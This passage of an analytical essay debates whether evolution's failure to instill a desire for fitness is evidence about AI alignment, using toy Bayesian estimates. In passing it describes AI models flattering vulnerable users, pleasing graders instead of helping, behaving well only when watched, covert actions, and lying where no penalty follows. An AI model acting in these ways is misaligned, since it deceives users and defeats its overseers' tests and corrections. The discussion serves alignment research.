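Pope extended this reasoning in 2023, arguing that if we understand why evolution turned out as it did, and the cause is absent from AI development, there is no reason to mention evolution in forecasts about AI at all. He imagines engineers who hear that a rival company, EVO-Inc., built cars that sometimes exploded. They find that insane space clowns run the company and use armed landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers can learn almost nothing from the explosions.

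One critic objected that if people had turned out to strive consciously for fitness, everyone would have counted that in favor of AI alignment, so the opposite finding must count against it. A defender of Pope replied that success would have helped the optimists a lot, but that failure doesn't help the pessimists. The critic is right in principle, but failure counts for so little that the defender is nearly right. With the 80% figure, success would have had a probability of 14% on the reliable hypothesis and 2% on the unreliable one, so observing it would have raised the probability of the reliable hypothesis from 50% to 87.5%. Failure lowers it by only about 3 points, because failure was likely on both hypotheses.

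Pope's conclusion that evolution is irrelevant therefore needs near certainty about why evolution failed. In the parable, the landmines explain every explosion. We know much less about how genes influence learned concepts. Most of the case that the genome can't access those concepts comes from Turner, who later gave a 30% chance that it can access several interesting mental events.

The 80% should also include only causes that AI training lacks. Of the four explanations for the missing desire for fitness, the lack of a concept of fitness and the length of an innate model hardly apply to a network that has read about fitness in pretraining. Late feedback applies to some AI tasks. The fourth, that desires for proxies served the genes better than a desire for fitness would have, applies to any model whose grader rewards a convincing fake more than honest work. Someone who moves 20 points out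 of the 80% for that reason ends up at 57% instead of 53%.

### The January 2026 argument, premise by premise

Peralice's argument in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* comes to this:

1. No feasible genome would reliably produce adults who care only about fitness, whatever their surroundings.
2. Some possible brains would care only about fitness.
3. Selection searches among genomes, while AI training searches among the "brains" themselves.
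4. So selection's failure is extremely weak evidence that training will fail.

The argument depends mostly on its claim about genomes, which Peralice treats as obvious. Turner's problem of information inaccessibility supports that claim better than any count of bits does. But "whatever their surroundings" is a very demanding standard. Sexual aversion to siblings depends on an ordinary childhood, and it still worked for most of our ancestors. A genome that made most people seek fitness in ordinary surroundings would have been a success by any sensible standard.

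Peralice also asks how DNA could possibly encode the concept of a molecule and the desire to copy it. But the same essay explains that selection spreads traits rather than molecules. A desire for many descendants like oneself is much easier for a brain to represent. In reply to a reader, Peralice granted that evolution could obviously have made us more obsessed with babies, and took the fact that it didn't as a sign of trade-offs.

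How far the genomic bottleneck excuses evolution's failure depends on what counts as failure. If success means an overriding desire for fitness in every environment, selection clearly failed, but it probably could not have succeeded. If success means a strong desire for children, selection could have succeeded, because innate circuits can detect babies' faces, cries and smells. But it is much less clear that selection failed by this measure, since most people do want children. Pessimists about AI training need a failure that was both clear and avoidable, and neither definition of success quite provides one.

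Peralice considers whether genomes close to ours would have done better, and answers that nobody knows that or how strong selection was. This is true, and it is a reason to keep the 80% below 100%, but the failure still counts as evidence.

A search might not find a fitness-seeking brain even if one is possible, because other brains behave the same way in training. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that a good future requires specifying 100 bits of an AI's goals, which would mean hitting a target that makes up one part in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) of the possibilities. He thinks current methods might supply a few of those bits, and compares the effort to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a crude text generator on the surviving ones. The optimist suspects the target is more forgiving, and asks how much it would matter if a reconstructed play were only a plausible approximation.

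Both sides can agree that the amount of information isn't the obstacle to giving an AI the intended goal. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that natural selection could put only a handful of bits per generation into our ancestors' genes, and that gradient descent can learn more from a thousand batches of text than selection does in a thousand generations. Pessimists have to argue that the information from training fails to separate the intended goal from others that score equally well.

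The claim that training searches among brains correctly describes the mechanism. Yudkowsky has replied that gradient descent is blunter and less simple than natural selection, and therefore harder to use for alignment. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope answers that selection was the messier process, because it could optimize a learning process only indirectly, through the genome. The claim about training is somewhat weaker for an agent that keeps notes or goes on learning after release, since the developers then train only part of what determines its behavior.

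If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is less comforting than it sounds. Discarding evolution's failure as evidence only returns us to what we believed before we considered it. Someone who already thought there was about a 50% chance that training does not reliably instill what developers want would still think so.

Pope also objects to how people use modern life as a test. Pessimists describe humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed among supermarkets and contraceptives. Pope replies that nobody alive today was trained on the savannah. Each person learns from birth to death, so ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of the same design on different data, which should produce different results. This argument works well for learned values but less well for the book's example of sweeteners, because the liking for sweetness is innate.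 An adult who first tastes ice cream at forty can enjoy it without having grown up with it.

### What defenders of the analogy reply

None of this undermines the weak conclusion, which Peralice accepts, that selecting for something can produce an agent that doesn't want that thing. One example is enough to refute a universal claim, however likely that example was, so evolution refutes what the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* calls the naive mirroring expectation, that an agent trained on a reward will come to pursue that reward. The optimist agrees that this expectation is foolish and hopes somebody talks its believers out of it. She defends the narrower claim that, for some training goals and methods, people can predict what the agent will end up doing and choose the training accordingly.

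They then turn to whether anyone could have predicted the human case. The optimist thinks that aliens who watched our ancestors could have foreseen that civilized people would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. The pessimist agrees that sane aliens could have, but adds that they would also foresee current models caring about things so strange that no human language has words for them. Neither offers evidence about what the aliens would conclude, but the exchange raises a more useful question, which is whether the failure followed predictably from the mechanism. If it did, developers who understand their own mechanism have some hope of avoiding a similar failure.

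The most important reply to Peralice's essay came from a reader, who wrote that the underlying argument never needed evolution. The argument is that achieving a low loss in a system with a vast number of adjustable parts doesn't determine how the system achieves it, so we can't confidently infer how it will behave in unfamiliar situations without studying it further. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, perhaps the central example. The network with one rule and one cue is another example, and it has only two weights and no genome.

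Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a version of this argument. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that a chatbot's training data fits two targets equally well: doing what really helps people and doing what makes people say it helped. They think models have mostly learned the second, and cite chatbots that flattered users even when the users were at risk of psychosis. They compare this to a squirrel's urge to hoard nuts, but the evidence about chatbots doesn't depend on that comparison. They also expect trouble from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology.

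Soares had made a similar forecast in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He expected trained minds to want an odd assortment of things that correlated with good scores in training, not what their developers trained them to want. He again used human food as his example, noting that people like ice cream frozen but not melted.

The reply that training leaves goals open is correct, but it doesn't establish how likely bad goals are. Many programs add correctly up to some huge number and fail beyond it, yet even the pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* guesses that the shortest program that passes an addition test would keep adding correctly. Which solution a learner finds depends on its biases, its data and its starting point. The evolution analogy was supposed to show that the learner would probably find a bad one. Without the analogy, defenders need another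 reason to think so.

The supplement gives less of a direct answer to the bottleneck argument than critics would like. Besides conjecturing that a narrow genome favored sincere honesty, Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who train models to natural selection rather than to an engineer, since these people choose what to reward without knowing what structures will result. In a footnote, they warn against loose biological analogies and recommend care even with narrow ones. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, a review of their book, praises its treatment of evolution but finds that it mostly answers naive objections and leaves out those that informed critics raise.

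### Evidence that comes from AI

Peralice recommends that we stop using analogies now that better evidence exists. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, which is a reasonable guide to the next war if nothing else is known about it. It would be absurd to estimate the casualties of a war already under way from that figure, because even poor reports from the front are more informative. On this view, analogies with evolution may have been reasonable in 2005, but experiments on real models are now more informative.

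The numerical example shows how much such experiments could change our estimate. Suppose a test gives a good result that is three times as likely under the reliable hypothesis as under the unreliable one. If we put the unreliable hypothesis at 75% after evolution's failure, the result would lower that to 50%. If we put it at only 53%, the result would lower that to about 28%.

Tests need the same scrutiny, though. Soares imagines a country that is considering Bob for dictator and first makes him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople can still beat him up, so his behavior there is a poor guide to what he would do if he commanded an army. Suppose Bob would pass with probability 0.9 if he is trustworthy and 0.3 if he isn't. If there is also an 80% chance that anyone sensible would pass while the townspeople are watching, those probabilities rise to 0.98 and 0.86, and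 passing becomes as weak a piece of evidence as evolution's failure was.

So a good result from an AI model counts most when the model could have misbehaved and had no sign that anyone would notice. The experiments on covert actions only partly meet that condition, because the training that made covert actions rarer also made the models reason more often about tests. They are still better evidence about AI training than fitness is, because they involve the right mechanism and because we can measure the problem and try to reduce it.

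### Hopeful cases deserve the same discount

People who reject the evolution analogy often cite evolution's successes. Most parents love their children, most siblings find each other sexually repellent, and people generally care about others even though no gene encodes the concept of another person. But if peculiarities of the genome explain why evolution failed to make humans value genetic fitness, they may also explain these successes, in which case we can learn little about AI from them.

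One reason for caution is that people choose these examples after looking at the results. Suppose selection favored 20 different constraints in our ancestors, and that each had only a 10% chance of taking hold if the unreliable hypothesis is true. The chance that at least one took hold would still be

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the reliable hypothesis is true, the probability of finding at least one sturdy constraint is close to 1, but it is nearly as high if the hypothesis is false. Finding one, such as sibling aversion, therefore raises the probability of the reliable hypothesis from 50% to only about 53%. A fairer test would list the constraints that selection should have favored before checking which ones people have, because two successes out of 20 would mean something very different from 14 out of 20.

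Another reason is that evolution may have succeeded by means that developers lack. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares guess at why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. They suggest that our ancestors needed to predict one another and had similar brains, so selection could easily reuse each person's brain as a model of other people. Because imagining a feeling was not fully separate from having it, sympathy developed. A network has no humanlike body and doesn't begin with a humanlike brain to reuse. They compare expecting it to develop sympathy anyway to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood.

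They add that good luck also shaped learned values. They think belief in a God who made all people equal helped end slavery, and that a different species would have responded differently to the same sermons.

The comparison with robot arms is too hasty for language models. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model can predict drunk people's words without getting drunk. But the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o activated on quotations from unsavory characters and also controlled the model's own misconduct. The machinery for representing other speakers overlaps with the machinery for acting there too. This isn't evidence that the model feels anything, but it suggests that training on human text can give a network a leak of its own, and that the leak can transmit cruelty as easily as kindness.

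Both sides of the debate cite parental love. Optimists see it as an example of lasting care for someone weaker. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* sees it as a failure of evolution, because parents would go on loving children who had moved their minds into computers and left their DNA behind. Soares makes the same observation. Both readings are accurate, and which one applies to AI depends on whether the developer is more like the child or the genes. An AI that stayed devoted to people after its training had stopped mattering would be good for people. But parents came to love their children through birth, hormones and infant cries, and a training run contains none of these.

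Dogs are a somewhat better case, because breeders chose what to select for, as developers do. The selective-breeding essay adds that human reward circuits often reward lying, cheating and cruelty, which breeders and developers don't have to reward. But the optimist in *The Standard Analogy* notes that breeding works only with traits the wild animal already has. A dog's gentleness comes partly from the wolf, just as a model's good behavior comes partly from the pretrained network. Developers can use this parallel if they don't attribute all of that behavior to later training.

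### Whether a narrow channel helps

The bottleneck may also have had a benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture that it favored sincere honesty, which takes less information to encode than a complete guide to lying, whereas a model trained by gradient descent has room for such a guide.

A toy calculation shows how a genome's limited capacity can favor a general disposition over specific habits. Suppose an agent faces 100 kinds of situation in which it might lie. Storing a separate habit for each takes 20 bits, and storing one general disposition to be honest takes 500 bits. A genome with 1,000 bits to spare can't hold the full list of habits, which needs 2,000, so selection can only use the disposition. A network with a trillion weights can hold either one. If both fit the training data equally well, the data won't favor either, and an agent with the list has no habit to guide it in a 101st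 kind of situation.

But suppose a crude rule, such as refraining from dishonesty whenever somebody is watching closely, takes 50 bits and gives an acceptable answer in 95 of the 100 situations. The narrow channel favors that rule over honesty. Bottlenecks favor whatever is short and works well enough, and sweetness was a shorter description of good food than nutrition was. The same narrowness that might explain why some people are sincerely honest also explains why people drink cola, which is sweet but has little nutritional value.

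Genes would also need some way to encode a disposition against deception. Without an innate cue for deception, the closest available substitute was probably guilt over a friend's disappointment.

The part about gradient descent has some support. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from 2024, has 126 layers with about four sequential operations each, so it performs roughly 500 steps of computation before producing a token. They make what they call a wild guess that such a model is largely an enormous collection of shallow memorized patterns, somewhat like the mind of a beaver building a dam. In August 2025 they wrote that newer models already seemed less shallow. Simulated runners that Shuvaev and colleagues compressed into a small genome also learned to run properly, while uncompressed ones learned to tumble.

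Anthropic's dilemmas provide better evidence. Training on near-copies of the test reduced misconduct only a little, while training on explanations of why to behave well reduced it much more, and the improvement carried over to other situations. We would expect the first result from a learner with room for narrow habits. The second shows that developers can teach a broader lesson through the same wide channel by changing the data.

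Varied training data has some of the same effect as a bottleneck. Each new kind of situation adds 20 bits to the list of habits and none to the general disposition, and each example strengthens the general disposition but only one of the habits. Gradient descent also mildly favors simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. But variety also favors relying on a cue that is always present, so developers would still have to find the cue and vary it.

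### Limits on conduct

Evolution failed to instill a goal, so applying that failure to constraints takes a further inference. Suppose there is an even chance that constraints and goals succeed or fail together, and that otherwise evolution tells us nothing about constraints. The 75% from the first calculation then drops to 62.5% for constraints, and the 53% drops below 52%. These numbers are as invented as the others, but whatever the right ones are, the evidence gets weaker with each step away from fitness.

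Human dishonesty is similarly weak evidence about whether AI can be trained to be honest. Without an innate signal for deception, selection could not have directly built in a ban on it, even if a ban would have improved fitness. Developers, however, can write examples and explanations that use the concept.

Just as a genome can attach reward only to what innate circuits detect, a developer can attach reward only to what a grader detects. This limit does not depend on the size of the channel, and it hardly matters for many constraints. If a model must not delete files without permission, the computer's log records whether it did. But whether a model deceived somebody depends on what it believed, and a grader who sees only the answer may mistake a lie for an error. The analogy with evolution is therefore closer when developers rely on reward to teach honesty than when they use it to protect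 files. Unlike selection, though, developers can also teach the rule through text and try to read the model's internal activity.

Constraints also behave differently from goals as an agent becomes more capable. Soares argues that a small mismatch between goals grows as an agent optimizes harder, because two similar standards usually favor very different outcomes at the extremes. In the selective-breeding essay's example, superintelligent dogs who loved their owners might build a world full of ideal owners, more patient and playful than any human, and have no further use for us. A dog with the same affection and a firm rule against harming or replacing people would not do this.

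More capability still puts pressure on a constraint, because an agent that wants a result will find plans the rule doesn't cover. How hard it looks for them depends on why it follows the rule. Siblings don't look for ways around their aversion to incest, because disgust removes the desire. A model that avoids lying only because it expects a penalty still wants to lie, and as its planning improves, it becomes more likely to find a lie that won't be penalized.
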